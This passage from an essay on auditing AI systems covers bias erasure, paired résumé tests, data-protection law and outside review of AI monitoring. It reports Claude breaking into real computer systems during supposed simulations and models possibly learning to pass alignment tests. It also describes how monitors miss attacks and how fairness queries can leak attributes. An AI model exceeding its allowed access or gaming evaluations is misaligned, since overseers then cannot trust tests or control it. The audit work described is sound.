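An auditor who has the eraser can try to reverse it, as a knowledgeable attacker would. The auditor can use the fitting data to see what the company counted as "gender" and to confirm that the test examples are new, which matters because LEACE always passes a linear test on the data it was fitted on. The new examples also need task labels, because the X-ray audits described earlier passed while the embeddings still leaked. The test set must also be large. With 1,000 new résumés split evenly between men and women, a probe that can't detect gender will usually score within about 3 points of 50%, so the test can't rule out a leak smaller than that. With 10,000, the margin is about 1 point.

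Erasure also takes a tool away from the auditor. If the application form has no field for gender, an auditor could use a gender probe on an unedited screener to estimate each applicant's gender. After a successful erasure, the auditor has to get that information elsewhere, so the company has a good reason to keep a copy of the unedited model.

An auditor needs more than a monitor's AUROC, because an update can leave the AUROC unchanged while the false-alarm rate at the old threshold rises ninefold. Alarm records show how often alarms were right, but not which attacks the monitor missed. In the earlier example of 10 million requests, the probe missed 100 of the 1,000 harmful ones. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged requests would have only about a 10% chance of including any of those 100. An auditor therefore has to plant attacks and count how many the monitor catches.

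A monitor also can't flag anything it never receives. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims about how those companies monitor the models they use internally. These claims include that monitors cover every place where the company runs its models, that they would detect a model operating outside the company's control, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. The last claim matters because companies often build monitors from their own models.

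Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how an outside review can expose a gap in coverage before the reviewers analyse anything. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations, and it reported three. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

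Reliance is the easiest of the three to test from outside. An auditor can submit the same résumé under a man's name and a woman's name without knowing anything about real applicants. But the auditor needs the deployed version of the model and the employer's real prompt, since Karvonen and Marks found large gaps only after adding realistic details like these. The auditor can't rely on the model's written explanations instead, because the explanations in their study never mentioned race or gender. Detecting a small gap takes many pairs of résumés. If changing the name changes 5% of decisions in one direction and 4% in the other, the gap is 1 percentage point, but with 1,000 pairs the margin of error is almost 2 points.

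A paired test also misses part of what people mean by unfairness. A screener might ignore names and still reject women more often because it marks down career breaks. To detect this, an auditor has to compare results for real male and female applicants.

### Awareness and blindness

Measuring a disparity requires knowing who belongs to which group, and many organisations either don't have this information or aren't allowed to collect it. In *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2020) argue that organisations should collect it. Their example is a system that reads CVs and proposes starting salaries, trained on data from a time when women were paid less. Deleting the gender column doesn't help much, because proxies remain, such as grammatical endings, or the age at which someone entered university in a country where only men do military service. Ruf and Detyniecki, who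 work for the insurer AXA, accept that storing sensitive attributes is a privacy risk, but think that ignoring the groups is the greater risk.

The case for blindness is that people can't misuse information they don't have. A recruiter who sees an applicant's race can discriminate based on it, and a company that keeps a list of its customers' religions can lose the list or be forced to hand it over. Applicants may also distrust a question about race, even when there is a good reason to ask it.

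The United States has tried both policies in lending. *Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2020) describes how federal law required mortgage lenders to record applicants' race and sex but largely forbade other consumer lenders to do so. The Federal Reserve considered lifting the ban in 1995 and 1998 but kept it both times. It feared recording race would lead to discrimination, and lenders said the question could put off minority applicants. Supporters of lifting the ban replied that the same prediction had not come true for mortgages.

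Activists used the mortgage data to put pressure on banks, and lending to minority and low-income neighbourhoods rose significantly in the early 1990s. Bogen and colleagues caution that the data may only have recorded a change already under way. For other loans, even a basic study was hard. When Congress asked in the 2000s whether credit scores were discriminatory, the Federal Reserve had to match credit records to Social Security files to find out.

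Awareness is the better approach for measurement, and I think most readers of the lending history would agree, but that doesn't settle who should hold the data. An auditor needs to know which groups people belong to, but the decision-maker usually doesn't.

### Measuring a gap without seeing the groups

In one common arrangement, a compliance team holds the sensitive attributes and the developers cannot see them. The developers send the team a model's decisions, and the team replies with the gap between the groups. Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2023), in *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, show that these replies can reveal individuals' sensitive attributes.

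Suppose the test set has 600 men and 400 women, and the gap is the men's acceptance rate minus the women's. A developer asks for the gap, changes one applicant's result from rejection to acceptance, and asks again. The gap rises by 1/600 (0.17 percentage points) if the applicant is a man and falls by 1/400 (0.25 percentage points) if the applicant is a woman. The model is almost equally accurate before and after the change, so the request looks routine. Repeating this for each applicant reveals everyone's gender. When one group is small, far fewer queries are enough, because the number needed grows with N log(n/N), where N is the size of the smaller group and n is the size of the test set.

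As a remedy, Hamman and colleagues add random noise to each answer using differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. The noise has to be large enough to hide the effect of any one applicant's group on the answer, which is about 0.4 points here. That would barely blur a gap of 5 points. But with 10 women among 1,000 applicants, one person can change the gap by about 10 points, and noise large enough to hide that will hide most disparities too. Noisy answers therefore work worst for small minorities, who may most need the audit. The team also has to limit the number of queries or add more noise with each one, since a developer could otherwise average the noise away.

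Some systems use encryption to let developers train and test a model on attributes they can't read. This protects the stored data, but developers who receive the exact gap at the end can still use the same trick as before, so a careful audit would use both encryption and noise.

The third compromise is to infer the groups. In 2013 US regulators found that Ally Financial, a car lender, had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers. Nobody had recorded the borrowers' race, so the regulators estimated it from surnames and addresses to decide who should share in an $80 million settlement. Bogen and colleagues report that some White borrowers received cheques by mistake.

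Errors like these also distort the measurement. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, a screener accepts 30% of the men and 20% of the women, and an auditor guesses gender correctly 90% of the time for both. The acceptance rate is then 29% for people labelled men and 21% for those labelled women, so the measured gap is 8 points instead of 10. An auditor who knows the error rate can correct for this, provided the errors are unrelated to the decisions.

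When a probe infers gender from the screener's own activations, the probe's errors may well be related to the screener's decisions. If the screener marks down résumés that read as female, it will more often accept women whose résumés read as male, and the probe will label those women as men. The measured gap between men's and women's acceptance rates could then be larger than the real one. An auditor should check any inferred labels against a sample of people who have stated their gender.

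### The law in December 2026

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion and health. An employer in the EU needs a special legal basis to record race or health, but only an ordinary one to record gender, because gender isn't a special category.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, widened the special permission for detecting and correcting bias. The AI Act of 2024 had offered it only to providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or put them on the market. The omnibus deleted that provision, Article 10(5), and put a new Article 4a in its place. This also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, such as an employer with a résumé screener, and the providers and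 users of other AI systems and models. All of them must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job.
- Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and the organisation protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
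- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Processing must also be strictly necessary. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for that limit in January, as the National Law Review reported, and the final text keeps it.

These conditions protect applicants, but several of them make an outside audit harder. The ban on access by other parties could stop an auditor from seeing the labels, and it isn't clear whether an auditor under contract on the company's premises counts as another party. The safest course is for the company to run the auditor's tests and return the totals. Because the labels must be deleted, an auditor who comes back after the next update may have none to reuse. The permission also applies only where synthetic data won't do. Invented pairs of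 applicants can show whether the screener reacts to names, so an employer who only wants to know that probably can't rely on the permission. An employer who wants to measure the gap between real groups has a stronger case for using it.

Article 4a has applied since 27 July 2026. The duties on high-risk systems that it supports, including the duty to look for bias, start on 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For other systems, the omnibus permits looking for bias but doesn't require it.

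It also strengthens official auditors. The European Commission's AI Office can order companies under its direct supervision to give it access to their systems and keep relevant data, and it can appoint independent experts. National bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can obtain documentation through the market regulators. Documents may be enough to check how a company fitted an eraser or chose a threshold, but testing whether a model relies on a sensitive concept requires access to the running model.

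Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers two kinds of employment discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group more than another, unless the employer can show that the practice is job-related and necessary. An employer can't defend against a disparate impact claim without knowing the groups' results. Bogen and colleagues found in 2020 that many large employers had to collect applicants' demographic data. Companies that sell hiring software had much less guidance.

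In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order did not repeal Title VII's disparate-impact provision, under which applicants can still sue on their own.

### Whether editing a gender direction uses gender

A 1991 amendment to Title VII forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex, so an employer can't set separate thresholds for men and women the way a hospital might for groups of patients. It is less clear whether the amendment forbids Karvonen and Marks's edit.

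The edit applies one formula to everyone without the employer looking up an applicant's gender, which one could compare to covering the names on résumés. But the company built the direction from examples labelled by gender, and the formula moves each activation according to its position along that direction, so women's activations tend to move one way and men's the other. In Karvonen and Marks's tests the original bias favoured women, so some women would lose an interview because of the edit. One of them could argue that the employer had altered her result because of her sex, and the employer would answer that she had only been ahead because of the original bias.

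In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because White candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment. An employer can discard results for that reason only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court also said that employers may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before they give it. By analogy, an employer would be on safer ground if it built and tested the edit before scoring any applicants than if it switched the edit on after seeing who had been rejected.

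That is only an analogy, because the case did not concern a model's internals. Neither Title VII nor Article 4a mentions edits to activations, so employers should treat the question as unsettled. A reliance penalty raises a weaker form of the question, because the company uses gender labels during training but the finished model makes no adjustment when scoring an applicant. Hamman and colleagues note that lawyers and researchers still debate even the use of such labels in training.

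### When the probe creates the record

Monitoring also puts privacy at risk. As with the chatbot dashboard, saving a probe's output can create a record of someone's race or health that they never disclosed. People can't correct a guess they don't know about, and a wrong guess can do as much harm as a right one. If the record is stolen, the harm is the same whether a probe inferred the information or the person disclosed it.

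LEACE estimates each applicant's gender in order to remove it, so it briefly produces the same guess as a monitor, but nobody keeps that guess. A company can treat a monitor's output the same way by adding each score to a running total for the group and then discarding it. It can also run the probe only on a sample, let only a compliance team use it, and refuse to report on very small groups. Ruf and Detyniecki recommend access limits of this kind for sensitive attributes in general.

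These replies are valid but incomplete. Totals can leak information too, as the compliance team's answers did, and a company that keeps the résumés and the probe can recreate the deleted guesses. Erasing the concept from the screener's activations wouldn't prevent that, because the company could train a new model on the résumés. Erasure protects privacy best when the people who receive the embeddings don't have the original documents.

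A safety monitor's alarm records can be as sensitive as inferences about a protected attribute, even though the monitor doesn't usually aim to make such inferences. To check whether an alarm was justified, an auditor has to read the conversation. At the rates in the earlier example of Anthropic's system, at least 4,000 of 5,000 flagged exchanges would be harmless, and some would come from nurses or patients asking about drugs and infections. Reporting only totals would protect these people, but the auditor would then have to rely on the company's judgement of which alarms were false.

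### How far outsiders could judge Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company didn't intend, and includes an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of the models. In October, METR staff reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

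The reviewers had little evidence about the monitoring. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, did not test the monitors themselves, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. The internal version did contain examples missing from the public one, and these led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions, so there is no sign that the right to veto affected this review. But readers can learn this only when a review is published.

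The terms have since improved. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over the risk analysis they publish. Giving an auditor more access doesn't necessarily give readers more evidence. METR had high access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI speeds up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence, which is better than not disclosing them, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

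Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. She adds that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that the models learned in training to do well on them. Anthropic's report numbers its claims, but several are that some kind of misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", which hardly any single observation could refute. A claim about a probe can be much more exact. A company could state that its monitor covers all internal use, catches 90% of planted attacks at a given threshold and raises false alarms on 1% of ordinary traffic, and an auditor with access to the running system could check each figure.
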